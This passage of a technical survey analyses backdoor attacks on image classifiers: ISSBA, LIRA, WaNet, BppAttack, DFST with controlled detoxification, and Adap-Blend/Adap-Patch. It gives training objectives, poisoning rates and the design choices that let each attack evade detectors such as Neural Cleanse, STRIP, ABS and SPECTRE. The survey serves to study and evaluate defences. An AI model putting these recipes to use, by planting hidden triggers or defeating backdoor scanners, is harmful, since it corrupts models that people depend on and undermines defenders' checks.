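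The face result also changes the explanation for Neural Cleanse's failure on faces. Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that works on every input, and a pixel change that works on 98.1% of faces is close to that. ISSBA probably evaded detection because its trigger covers the whole image, which also lets some fixed patterns evade Neural Cleanse.

### LIRA: the smallest change that the classifier will learn

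In ISSBA, the encoder is finished before the classifier's training begins. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, train the two together, as Nguyen and Tran do, but with a strict limit on how far any pixel may move. The trigger function is

T(x) = x + g(x), with every value of g(x) between −ε and ε.

Doan and colleagues set the training up as one optimisation problem inside another. The outer problem concerns the classifier f, which should minimise

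α · loss(f(x), y) + β · loss(f(T\*(x)), t)

over the training pictures. The inner problem defines T\*. For any given classifier, T\* is the trigger function within the limit ε that minimises loss(f(T(x)), t), or in other words the one that sends the most pictures to the target class with the greatest confidence. The classifier thus trains against the trigger function that suits it best, and that function changes whenever the classifier does. Doan and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight, with α = β = 0.5.

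Solving the inner problem completely after every change to the classifier would take far too long, so they approximate it in two stages.

In Stage I, each round lasts one epoch, a full pass through the training data. The classifier trains on clean pictures and on pictures triggered by the current generator, which stays fixed for the round. A copy of the generator trains with the changing classifier and replaces the original when the round ends. Doan and colleagues found that training could stall if both networks were updated at every step. The backdoor loss quickly fell to zero, and the classifier then improved only slowly on clean pictures. They compare the process to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks are trained against each other. The comparison is loose because both networks here lower the same backdoor loss, and the only conflict is with clean accuracy.

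In Stage II, the generator stays fixed and only the classifier continues to train. This stage is needed because clean accuracy takes hundreds of epochs to reach its normal level on most datasets. In *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) allocate 50 of the 1,000 training epochs to Stage I.

With ε = 0.005, the attack success rate was 100% (rounded to the nearest per cent) on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, and clean accuracy matched that of ordinary training. Doan and colleagues explained the attack to 40 people, then showed them 25 clean traffic signs mixed with 25 triggered ones. They were wrong 50.4% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 28.0% for WaNet's warped images.

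A limit this tight could cause the attacker practical problems. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, 0.005 is about 1.3 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The attack also worked almost perfectly at 0.002, about half a step, but saving such a picture to a file could round much of the trigger away.

LIRA passed Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Fine-Pruning in tests by Doan and colleagues. The paper states Neural Cleanse's rule backwards, saying that an index below 2 indicates a backdoor when the rule is above 2, but it correctly treats low scores as good for the attacker. Doan and colleagues explain the STRIP result by noting that each trigger depends on its picture, so the sum of two pictures' triggers is generally not the trigger for the sum of the pictures. A simpler possible explanation is that blending weakens an already faint perturbation, so even a fixed one of this size might not survive.

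It is not known whether LIRA's triggers are specific to their pictures. The objective has no diversity term or cross-trigger term, and Doan and colleagues did not test one picture's trigger on another. They state that the perturbation varies because the generator takes the picture as input. But Nguyen and Tran's generator also took the picture as input, and without those two terms it produced the same pattern every time.

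### Access, exclusivity and cost

| | Input-Aware | ISSBA | LIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | All of training | Some training data | All of training |
| What makes triggers differ | Diversity loss | The encoder's design | The generator's design |
| Does training penalise borrowed triggers? | Yes | No | No |
| Success of borrowed triggers | Low | 23.3% (ImageNet), 98.1% (faces) | Not tested |
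| Cost of training | About 600 epochs | Encoder: 7 h 35 min (ImageNet), 3 h 40 min (faces) | 1,000 epochs |

The difference in access explains most of the other differences between these attacks. Nguyen and Tran, and Doan and colleagues, use the classifier's loss to adjust the generator, which they can do only because they also train the classifier. Each generator is fitted to one classifier, so attacking a new network requires training a new generator. An ISSBA attacker can reuse the encoder, even on a different dataset. Attack success was 99.5% when Li and colleagues poisoned the face data with an encoder trained on ImageNet, and 99.4% when they poisoned ImageNet with an encoder trained on the face data.

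The training times in the table are hard to compare because the pictures and machines differed. A supply-chain attacker has to train the classifier in any case, and Doan and colleagues report that LIRA took about as long to train as WaNet. The ISSBA attacker trains only the encoder and leaves the classifier to the victim, but has to get thousands of altered pictures into the victim's dataset. Once trained, all of the generators are fast. Input-Aware takes about 3 milliseconds for a small picture, and ISSBA takes about 0.2 seconds for a larger one.

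A data-poisoning attacker could imitate the cross-trigger mode by adding pictures that have correct labels but carry triggers made for other pictures. This would require altering more pictures, and ISSBA does not do it.

### Does one encoder leave one trace?

*UMD* (2023), a paper on detecting backdoored models, argues that sample-specific triggers are generally less individual than they look. Every triggered picture has passed through the same function, which may be an entire neural network, and only the resulting pixel changes vary. A defender who cannot reconstruct the function may still approximate its effect inside the classifier. The method searches for the smallest vector w that, when added to the activations of an intermediate layer, moves most pictures of one class into another. If a single w does this unusually easily, the varied pixel changes probably have a common effect at that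 layer. The method detected WaNet well, but WaNet uses a single fixed warp, which makes it an easier case than a trained encoder.

For ISSBA, the best evidence of a common trace comes from Li and colleagues' experiments. They ran the encoder on 1,000 photographs from another collection and 1,000 pictures of random noise, all unlike the classifiers' training data. The backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of them. Random noise has no objects or faces for a trigger to match, so the classifiers were most likely responding to something the encoder adds to any picture. Li and colleagues do not report how the classifiers labelled the noise without the trigger, but it is unlikely that both would have put nearly all of it in the target class anyway.

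We would expect this from the training data. In ISSBA, every training picture that has passed through the encoder is labeled t. Any mark that the encoder always leaves is therefore a perfect cue for t, and no training example penalizes the classifier for using it.

Work on watermarks suggests what such a mark might look like in the pixels, since watermarking also hides a message in a picture, often with a similar encoder. Averaging many marked pictures cancels most of their individual content and leaves what they have in common. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) reports that averaging 5,000 pictures revealed a repeating grid for Stable Signature, which adapts its marks to each picture. HiDDeN, another adaptive method, blended its marks into the content best, so encoders seem to differ in how much of a shared pattern they leave. Subtracting the recovered pattern may also fail to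 remove an adaptive watermark, so the visible pattern need not be the part that carries the message. These results are only an analogy for ISSBA, whose encoder follows a different design, StegaStamp.

A more recent experiment found a common trace of ISSBA in the classifier's features. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, start with a classifier trained on the suspect data and 30 clean pictures per class. For each suspect sample, they find the weighted average of the features of clean pictures in the same class that is closest to the sample's features. They subtract this average, leaving what clean pictures of that class cannot account for. They then look for a shift in one direction that many of these remainders share. If one class has a much stronger shift than the others, they remove the samples in it that lie far along that direction.

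The method detected 100% of the ISSBA samples on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 99.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, and wrongly flagged at most 1.37% of clean samples. It relied heavily on the common direction, because when Yang and colleagues ranked samples only by the size of the remainder, average detection across all the attacks they tested fell from 99.71% to 70.23% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.87% to 15.97% on CIFAR-100.

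Poisoned pictures may have a trace in their features without having one in their pixels. The classifier has learned to send them all to the same class, and that alone could push their features in the same direction. Whether the pixels also contain a trace makes little difference to a defender who has the training data, but it matters more to someone who wants to recognise triggered pictures without access to a backdoored model.

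The strongest evidence against a common trace comes from another encoder-based attack, described in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The attack first adds something visible to the picture, such as dark red colouring along all its edges, then passes the picture through a network trained to remove such additions. The network removes most of the colour, and the faint remains serve as the trigger. Like ISSBA, the attack needs only poisoned data. At a 1% poisoning rate, it succeeded on about 94% of ImageNet pictures and more than 99% of faces. The denoising network took under three minutes to train.

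One encoder network produces all of these triggers, but a trigger made for one image almost never works on another. When Zhang and colleagues added one image's trigger to a different image, the attack succeeded at most 0.24% of the time on ImageNet and 1.52% on faces.

But triggers can fail this test and still leave a common trace. The averaging rule from earlier slightly blurs every picture, and a classifier could easily learn to recognise the blur. The pixel change the rule makes to one picture, however, follows that picture's edges, so adding that change to a second picture would print faint outlines of the first onto it without blurring it. The trigger would fail the reuse test even though every triggered picture had the same recognisable blur. Zhang and colleagues' network rebuilds the whole picture, so it may well leave a common trace too. Li and colleagues' reuse test has the same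 limitation, so the 23.3% on ImageNet could understate how much ISSBA's triggers have in common.

Of the three attacks, only Input-Aware's training works directly against a common cue. The generator may still leave a recognisable mark on everything it produces, but pictures with borrowed triggers carry that mark too and keep their correct labels, so the classifier cannot use it as a cue for outputting t.

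Even so, the triggered pictures produce unusual activity inside the network. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* introduces a detector that records which groups of features tend to be active together on clean pictures of each class, and flags inputs that depart from those combinations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 91.1% on dynamic backdoors, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. According to the paper, earlier methods fail because they rely on differences between averages. With Input-Aware, the features of clean and triggered pictures overlap so much that their averages differ little, but the combinations of active features differ more.

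ISSBA behaves differently in Yang and colleagues' comparison. SCAn, an older detector that depends on a difference between averages, found between 95.88% and 99.60% of ISSBA samples with no false alarms. The Beatrix detector found about 88% on two of the datasets but only 6.32% on CIFAR-100. This fits the difference in training. ISSBA lets the classifier use a common cue, which shifts all the poisoned samples the same way, while the cross-trigger mode removes that cue. However, Yang and colleagues did not test Input-Aware, so the contrast comes from experiments with different settings.

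## How can a change of shape, colour or style serve as a trigger?

A single fixed transformation changes every picture differently, as the averaging rule in the first section showed, so an attacker does not need a trained generator for this. The transformation can be as simple as a slight bend or a reduction in the number of colours.

The harder part is getting the classifier to learn the transformation itself, because a transformation changes a picture in several ways at once. Bending a picture moves its edges but also blurs them a little, and giving it the look of a sunrise adds a purple tint along with subtler changes. If the tint alone is enough to predict the target class, the network can learn the tint and ignore the rest. A plain colour filter can then activate the backdoor, and a defender can search for colour filters. WaNet, BppAttack and DFST address this by changing the training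 as well as the trigger.

### WaNet: one particular warp

WaNet bends every picture with the same warping field. For each pixel of the new picture, the field gives the horizontal and vertical displacement to the point in the old picture to copy from. If that point lies between pixels, the new value is a weighted average of the nearest ones. The averaging rule from earlier is such a warp, with a displacement of half a pixel to the right everywhere. WaNet's displacements vary smoothly across the picture, so one edge may shift left while another shifts up.

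Nguyen and Tran build the field in four steps:

1. Place a grid of k × k control points over the picture and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point.
2. Divide all the numbers by their mean absolute value and multiply them by a strength s.
3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points to get a displacement for every pixel.
4. Limit the displacements so that no pixel is copied from outside the picture.

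The second step gives every draw the same strength. For example, the numbers 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.2 have a mean absolute value of 0.2. With s = 0.5, they become 0.25, −0.75, 0.5 and −0.5, whose mean absolute value is 0.5. Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5, so 32 random numbers determine the trigger. The choice of numbers hardly matters, since eight different fields gave an average attack success rate of 99.40% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Nguyen and Tran avoided simple rotations and changes of perspective because ordinary photographs taken from another angle already contain them.

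Nguyen and Tran first trained networks on only clean and warped pictures. These networks did well on both, but Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor. For the aeroplane class on CIFAR-10, it recovered a few scattered points, a much smaller pattern than the aeroplane-like shape it found in a clean network. Nguyen and Tran concluded that the network had learned pixel-level artifacts of warping instead of the warp itself. They do not say what the artifacts were, but the slight blur from averaging neighbouring pixels may have been one.

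WaNet adds a third kind of training picture, called the noise mode. Each picture has a 10% chance of receiving the secret warp and the target label, and a 20% chance of receiving the secret warp plus a random extra displacement at every pixel while keeping its correct label. Otherwise it stays clean. The artifacts of warping now often appear with correct labels, so they no longer predict the target class. The cross-trigger mode of Input-Aware works the same way, with borrowed triggers in place of disturbed warps.

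With the noise mode, the Neural Cleanse index was below the threshold of 2 on all four datasets, and the recovered patterns looked like those of a clean network. Accuracy on noise-mode pictures was within 2.3 percentage points of accuracy on clean ones. The network could still respond to smooth warps other than the secret one, which Nguyen and Tran do not report testing. The noise mode's extra displacements are independent from pixel to pixel, so they make the picture rough, while the secret warp is smooth. A network could tell the two apart by that roughness alone.

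The attack succeeded on at least 98.78% of warped pictures in every dataset. It also worked when Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 98% of the clean ones correctly and 96% of the warped ones as the target class.

The human test of the warping attack had the same design as the one for LIRA. Participants took 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine and 17.4% of the genuine signs for warped, an overall error rate of 28.0%. The highest overall rate for the older attacks in the same test was 7.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so participants could still tell warped signs from genuine ones to some extent. The warped signs they caught most often included a circular one that was not quite round.

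### BppAttack: fewer colours

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, use a change that people find harder to see. They reduce the number of brightness levels in each colour channel (the red, green and blue parts of a picture). An ordinary picture uses 8 bits per channel, which allows 256 levels from 0 to 255. The attack rounds each value to the nearest of the 2ᵈ levels that d bits allow:

T(x) = round(x · (2ᵈ − 1) / 255) · 255 / (2ᵈ − 1).

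The default of d = 5 gives 32 levels, about 8.2 apart. The row 10, 20, 40, 80 becomes 8, 16, 41, 82 after rounding to whole numbers. No value moves by more than about 4.

Rounding can turn a smooth area such as a sky into visible bands. To prevent this, Wang, Zhai and Ma use dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to neighbours that have not yet been rounded. If rounding made a pixel slightly too dark, its neighbours start out slightly brighter, and the average brightness of the area stays close to the original.

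A change this small is also hard for a network to learn. Wang, Zhai and Ma report that ordinary training has trouble converging, and that the resulting backdoor is imprecise enough for a defender to recover part of it. They therefore use contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of pictures with the same label and pushes apart those of pictures with different labels. They also add adversarial examples to the training data. They make each one by adjusting a picture's pixels in small steps, without reducing its colours, until the network assigns it to the target class. These pictures serve as negative examples, so the network learns not to associate other faint changes with the target class.

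On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse gave an index above 2 after ordinary training and below 2 after the modified training. The modified training changed both the loss and the training examples, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

The table gives Wang, Zhai and Ma's results for both attacks as percentages. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, sorted here into eight classes by whether the person wears make-up, is smiling and has an open mouth.

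| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, BppAttack | 99.79 | 99.91 | 99.96 | 99.99 |
| ASR, WaNet | 99.86 | 99.55 | 98.78 | 99.33 |
| BA, BppAttack | 99.36 | 94.54 | 99.25 | 79.06 |
| BA, WaNet | 99.52 | 94.15 | 98.97 | 78.99 |
| BA, clean model | 99.67 | 94.88 | 99.31 | 79.14 |

The attack still worked well with 6 bits but was less successful with 7, where rounding changes a value by at most one level. It needs no trained generator, so it takes less time than ISSBA. On the same 200 ImageNet classes, it added 78 minutes to training, while ISSBA's encoder took 450.

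Wang, Zhai and Ma repeated the human test with 40 people. The participants were wrong about 49.4% of the pictures, which is no better than guessing. The figure for WaNet was 30.9%. A program could detect the altered pictures much better than a person, because a colour channel reduced to 5 bits contains at most 32 different values, and an ordinary photograph usually contains many more. Wang, Zhai and Ma acknowledge that a check of colour depth could expose the attack. Compressing or resizing the picture would fill in the missing values, but might also damage the trigger.

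Both attacks got past Neural Cleanse, STRIP, heatmap inspection and Fine-Pruning in the papers' own tests, although Fine-Pruning noticeably lowered BppAttack's success on CelebA. Both papers say STRIP fails because blending a triggered picture with another destroys the transformation.

Later experiments were less favourable. When Tajalli and colleagues ran WaNet on CIFAR-100 with 5% of the training set poisoned, benign accuracy fell from 73.3% to 66.8%, which an owner might well notice. They also found that faint triggers need more poisoned pictures. With 0.3% of Tiny-ImageNet poisoned, attack success was 87.94% for WaNet and only 4.72% for BppAttack. It was 99.84% for DFST, which changes the pixels far more than either. (These networks were all convolutional, and both WaNet and BppAttack mostly failed on a small vision transformer.)

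### DFST: the look of a sunrise

Cheng and colleagues use a visual style as the trigger in their Deep Feature Space Trojan attack (DFST). The trigger generator is a network that makes any picture look as if it was taken at sunrise.

To train it, they use CycleGAN, an existing method for translating pictures from one collection into the style of another. The attacker needs only two sets of pictures, in this case 250 photographs of sunrises and a tenth of the classifier's training pictures. The sets do not have to show the same scenes. CycleGAN trains one generator that adds the sunrise style and another that removes it. Two further networks, called discriminators, judge whether the results look like real members of each set. The training loss is

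discriminator losses + 10 × cycle loss + 1 × identity loss.

The cycle loss measures how much a picture has changed after both generators have processed it in turn. If the first generator turned a stop sign into a sunrise over the sea, the second could not restore the sign, so the loss forces the generators to keep the picture's content. The identity loss discourages a generator from changing pictures that already have the style it produces. After training, the attacker keeps only the generator that adds the sunrise style.

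The first stage of the attack is ordinary poisoning. On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues applied the sunrise style to 100 pictures per class, or 2% of the training set, and gave them the target label. The resulting network classified about 98% of sunrise-style pictures as the target class. It also assigned that class to pictures that had only been passed through a simple purple filter.

This is the shortcut described above. Every sunrise-style picture has a purplish tint, and no clean picture in the training set is an exception to the rule that purple means the target class. The early layers of a network can detect the tint because it is a simple function of the pixel colours, whereas the rest of the style involves more complicated patterns. Once the network has learned the tint, the loss on the poisoned pictures is low, so training does little to make it learn anything else.

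A scanner called ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) can detect this. It raises the activation of one neuron at a time and, if the prediction changes, searches for a small patch or a simple filter that activates the same neuron. In some of the poisoned networks, it found a filter equivalent to the purple one.

### Controlled detoxification

The second stage of DFST, which Cheng and colleagues call controlled detoxification, removes such shortcuts. Despite the name, it leaves the backdoor in place. It consists of the following steps, repeated several times.

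**Find the neurons that respond to the shortcut.** The attacker runs clean pictures and their sunrise versions through the network and compares the activations. Let b be a neuron's activation on the clean version and δ the increase on the sunrise version. Cheng and colleagues call the neuron compromised if

δ > λ · (largest activation in the layer) and δ > γ · b,

where λ and γ are thresholds that the attacker sets. Suppose that λ is 0.2, γ is 1 and the largest activation in the layer is 20. A neuron that goes from 2 to 10 has δ = 8, which exceeds both 4 and 2, so it is compromised. A neuron that goes from 0.01 to 0.1 has increased tenfold, but it fails the first condition because the increase is too small to matter.

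**Reconstruct the shortcut.** The attacker trains another network, the feature injector, to alter clean pictures so that they activate a compromised neuron. It minimises

−w₁ · (activation of the compromised neuron) + w₂ · (change in the other neurons) − w₃ · (similarity to the original picture) + w₄ · (loss for the target class),

where the w's are positive weights. The first two terms isolate what this neuron responds to. The third keeps the picture recognisable, and the fourth ensures that the change really does activate the backdoor. In the first round, the feature injector learned to apply a colour filter.

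The attacker runs clean pictures through the feature injector, gives the results their correct labels, adds them to the training set and retrains the network. On CIFAR-10, each round used 50 pictures per class. A purple ship now has the label "ship", while a ship in the full sunrise style still has the target label. Colour alone no longer separates the two pictures, so the network has to use something else in the style.

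That something else may be another shortcut, so one round is not enough. The process ends when the feature injector can no longer find a change that works or the attacker runs out of computing time.

The feature injector is slightly simpler than the trigger generator. Cheng and colleagues explain that its capacity limits how complex a shortcut it can find. This limit probably also protects the attack, because if the feature injector could reproduce the full sunrise style, the correctly labelled pictures would conflict with the poisoned ones, and training on them might remove the backdoor.

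The whole attack took several hours on one graphics card: about five for the generator, up to one and a half for poisoning, and between one and two and a half for detoxification.

### What detoxification changed

Cheng and colleagues tracked the networks over three rounds. In a VGG network (a common convolutional design) trained on GTSRB, the number of compromised neurons fell with each round, especially in the early layers. The number from which they could reconstruct a working trigger fell faster. They infer that the remaining neurons represented the trigger jointly, so examining them one at a time no longer revealed it. The injector's features also became more complex, from plain colour filters in the first two rounds to subtler changes in the third.

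For the six detoxified networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, attack success still ranged from 97.0% to 99.9%, and benign accuracy was at most 1.8 percentage points lower than before the attack.

The next table covers all nine networks they attacked. The accuracies are percentages measured after the first poisoning stage, and the last two columns show whether ABS detected the backdoor before and after detoxification. They used 20 people from VGG-Face, a face-recognition dataset, and 10 classes from ImageNet.

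| Dataset | Network | BA before attack | BA after poisoning | ASR | Neural Cleanse index | ABS before | ABS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 91.4 | 91.6 | 97.8 | 1.63 | Detected | Missed |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 92.5 | 93.0 | 98.0 | 1.85 | Detected | Missed |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 98.5 | 1.79 | Detected | Missed |
| GTSRB | NiN | 96.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 1.85 | Detected | Missed |
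| GTSRB | VGG | 97.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 1.53 | Detected | Missed |
| GTSRB | ResNet32 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 99.9 | 1.92 | Missed | Missed |
| VGG-Face | VGG | 83.1 | 80.7 | 85.2 | 1.44 | Missed | Missed |
| VGG-Face | ResNet50 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 92.0 | 1.80 | Missed | Missed |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 99.0 | 1.31 | Missed | Missed |

The ABS columns are the best evidence that detoxification works, but they cover only the five networks where ABS could detect the backdoor before detoxification, all trained on small images. In the other four, ABS missed the backdoor even while any shortcut was still there. ABS is also an easy test for this method, because it looks for single neurons that reveal a trigger, and detoxification removes exactly those.

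The Neural Cleanse results are weak evidence about the effect of detoxification. Cheng and colleagues attribute them to the style changing the whole picture, so that any fixed pattern that imitates it must be large. That explanation would also apply to a network with the purple shortcut.

Cheng and colleagues also tried Universal Litmus Patterns, a detector that learns from examples of clean and backdoored networks. It missed all three DFST networks they tested. However, it had been trained on 1,000 networks built for TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection, and they thought that training enough DFST networks to add to this set would take too many resources. The result shows that the detector did not generalise to a new kind of trigger, but it does not show that no detector could find DFST.

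A comparison with colour filters gives some independent evidence that detoxified DFST backdoors rely on something more robust than a tint. Cheng and colleagues took networks backdoored with three kinds of trigger and trained them further on clean pictures with small adversarial changes. On GTSRB, the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a simple filter fell from about 99% to between 42% and 44% under one version of this training, while the detoxified DFST backdoors stayed at 97% or above. However, the experiment did not include DFST networks without detoxification.

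*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the same researchers, shows that the detoxified backdoor can still be detected, assuming that a defender has caught an attack in progress and has a few triggered pictures. The method separates each picture into a clean version and a trigger, then uses the result to guide scans of other networks. On CIFAR-10, the original ABS missed 24 of 30 DFST networks and 25 of 30 WaNet networks. The guided version missed 5 and 3, with no false alarms among 30 clean networks in the DFST test and one in the WaNet test. The guidance came from five attacked networks of the same type, so the method does not solve the problem of a trigger that nobody has seen before. Wang, Mei and colleagues attempt this harder problem by searching for a transformation and its effect on the features together.

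### Would a person notice the style?

Unlike WaNet and BppAttack, DFST has not been tested on human viewers. Cheng and colleagues argue from examples that their pictures look more natural than those of earlier attacks. They also gave triggered pictures to the unattacked networks, which classified between 55% and 88% of them correctly. With an Instagram filter as the trigger, the range was 16% to 68%, although accuracy on ImageNet was slightly higher with the filter than with DFST.

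This test measures whether the content is still recognisable, not whether the style is noticeable. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the unattacked networks dropped from over 91% to about 55–61%, so the change is substantial. Wang, Zhai and Ma call DFST's triggers obvious to a human inspector, but a person who sees only the triggered picture may not find a sunrise suspicious. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that pixel distances do not accurately capture the changes made by filters and styles.

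### Correctly labelled counterexamples

WaNet, BppAttack and DFST all add a third part to the training loss from the first section. In outline, the network minimises

loss on clean pairs (x, y) + loss on triggered pairs (T(x), t) + loss on counterexamples (C(x), y),

where C(x) is a picture that has the shortcut but not the full trigger. BppAttack uses a contrastive loss, so the formula fits it only loosely.

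| | WaNet | BppAttack | DFST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut to rule out | Pixel artifacts of warping | Other faint pixel changes | A colour tint, then subtler features |
| Counterexample | The secret warp with random disturbances | An adversarial example | A picture altered by the feature injector |
| What the attacker needs to make it | The warping field | The network during training | The network's activations after each round |

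WaNet and DFST succeeded almost as often without their counterexamples as with them. The counterexamples change which feature activates the backdoor, and therefore what a defender can find. In BppAttack, the modified training is also meant to make the faint trigger easier to learn.

All three papers assume a supply-chain attacker who fully controls training, and *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) notes that BppAttack requires control over both the data and the training process. But WaNet's counterexamples do not depend on the network, so an attacker can prepare them before training. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) turns WaNet into a data-poisoning attack by generating the warped and disturbed pictures once and adding them to the dataset. At Nguyen and Tran's original proportions, this alters 30% of the training pictures, two-thirds of which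 keep their correct labels.

An attacker who controls only the data could also use DFST's sunrise pictures, since DFST's first stage is ordinary poisoning. Detoxification is harder for this attacker because it requires access to the network's neurons and repeated retraining. The attacker could train a substitute network and use it to make the counterexamples, but the victim's network might learn a different shortcut.

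## How do attacks keep triggered inputs from standing out inside the model?

A trigger that is invisible in the picture can still stand out in the network's features. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured how far the features of poisoned pictures lie from those of genuine pictures in the target class. They used the silhouette score, which is near 0 when the two groups overlap and rises towards 1 as they move apart. On CIFAR-10, BadNets scored 0.47, and the sample-specific attacks scored only slightly lower, at 0.44 for Input-Aware and 0.39 for ISSBA.

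Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why triggered inputs stand out, neither of which depends on what the trigger looks like. First, to classify a triggered ship as an aeroplane, the network's response to the trigger has to outweigh its response to all the ship's features, so the network learns to respond too strongly to the trigger. Second, the trigger is a shortcut that requires none of the features used for ordinary classification, so training doesn't require the network to represent triggered and ordinary pictures alike.

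An attacker who controls only the data can respond by making the trigger insufficient on its own.

### Limiting the backdoor to one source class

The targeted contamination attack (TaCT) plants a backdoor that activates only on pictures from a chosen source class. As Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024) explain in *LFPD*, the attacker gives the target label to triggered pictures from that class, such as cars. The attacker also adds cover samples, which are triggered pictures from other classes with their correct labels, so a triggered picture of a dog is still labelled "dog". The network therefore has to combine the trigger with the features of a car, which makes the trigger dominate the features less.

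The drawback is that the backdoor no longer works on every picture. SSDT (source-specific and dynamic triggers) combines the same restriction with a trigger that changes from input to input.

TaCT hides poisoned samples from some detectors but not from the better ones. In Qi and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, with 150 poisoned images and 150 cover samples, Activation Clustering found 33.1% of the poisoned images and Spectral Signatures found 62.9%. SCAn and SPECTRE found all of them. SPECTRE is similar to Spectral Signatures but uses statistics that outliers cannot easily distort. On GTSRB, SCAn and SPECTRE found none of the poisoned images, but SPECTRE also missed every Blend and Input-Aware sample there, so its failure may not have been due mainly to TaCT.

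### Correct labels on triggered pictures from every class

Qi and colleagues extended the idea to a backdoor that works on all classes. Their attacker adds the trigger to pictures from every class, then gives some of them the target label and leaves the correct label on the rest. The mislabelled pictures, called payload samples, plant the backdoor. The correctly labelled pictures play a similar role to the counterexamples in Input-Aware and WaNet, but those counterexamples carry a borrowed or disturbed trigger, which the network can learn to tell from the real one. In Qi's attack, both groups carry the same kinds of trigger and the attacker splits them at random, so no simple rule separates them. To fit the labels, the network has to use each picture's content along with the trigger, so its features mix the two.

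The correctly labelled pictures also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses a weaker trigger in the training data than at test time, as Chen and colleagues did with their blended glasses. The attacker also varies the training trigger, so that the payload samples are less likely to form one compact group.

Adap-Blend applies this to the Blend attack. Half of the triggered pictures keep their correct labels. The attacker cuts the trigger image into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each triggered training picture at a strength of 0.15. At test time, the attacker blends in the whole image at 0.2. Adap-Patch uses four different patches and leaves the correct label on two-thirds of the triggered pictures. Each triggered training picture gets one partly transparent patch, while each triggered test picture gets two at full strength.

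The table gives Qi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, but omits the study's clean-label attack. Each attack shown used 150 samples with false target labels. The detector columns show the percentage of those samples that each method removed.

| Attack | ASR | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 |
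| Blend | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0 | 0 | 96.4 |
| ISSBA | 95.3 | 63.5 | 0 | 91.8 | 100 |
| Input-Aware | 97.5 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| TaCT | 96.5 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The SPECTRE column is the most informative, because SPECTRE caught nearly everything except the two adaptive attacks. A network retrained on the data it cleaned still had an attack success rate of 69.0% for Adap-Blend and 94.8% for Adap-Patch. The zeros for Activation Clustering are much weaker evidence, since it also found none of the Blend or ISSBA samples. Spectral Signatures removed about 4.5% of the clean images in these runs, so it still did somewhat better than chance.

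The correctly labelled pictures and the varied trigger both matter. Without the correctly labelled pictures, Adap-Blend's success rate was 89.0%, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the payload. With the correctly labelled pictures but an ordinary trigger, SPECTRE removed 28.0% and the success rate fell to 52.1%. When Qi and colleagues ran Adap-Patch's four patches without any correctly labelled pictures, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the samples, so varying the trigger is not enough to hide it.

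The results were less consistent on other datasets and networks. On GTSRB, Adap-Patch succeeded on only 63.1% of triggered pictures, and the Spectral Signatures defense removed 74.4% of its payload, although it also discarded a quarter of the clean data. With a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the payload of both attacks. Even on the main network, a boundary fitted with knowledge of which samples were poisoned still showed some difference between poisoned and clean samples.

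The disguise also hides the training samples better than the test inputs. When Qi and colleagues used STRIP to clean the training set, it found 21.3% of Adap-Patch's payload. When they used it to screen test inputs, it caught 99.9% of the triggered ones but also rejected 10% of clean pictures. The full-strength patches that restore the success rate are easy to detect. An attacker can choose other patches at test time to get past STRIP, but the attack then succeeds less often.

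### Why more poison can weaken the backdoor

When Tajalli and colleagues replicated Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10, the attack worked less well with more poisoned pictures, although adding more normally makes an attack more reliable. Its success rate was 92.2% with 0.3% of the training set poisoned but only 30.1% with 5%. Across 15 runs at 0.3%, which included three target classes, the lowest success rate was 71.5%. The 30.1% comes from a single ResNet18, but a VGG16 network gave a similar 28.7%.

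The balance between payload and correctly labelled samples might explain this, although neither paper tests the explanation. If the replication kept the original proportions and counted both kinds of sample towards the poisoning rate, there would be 50 payload samples and 100 correctly labelled ones at 0.3%. The network could memorise the 100 as exceptions while still learning to associate the trigger with the target class, and the stronger test trigger would then be enough to activate the backdoor. At 5%, there would be about 833 payload samples and 1,667 correctly labelled ones, which may be enough for the network to learn that a triggered picture keeps its correct label two times out of three.

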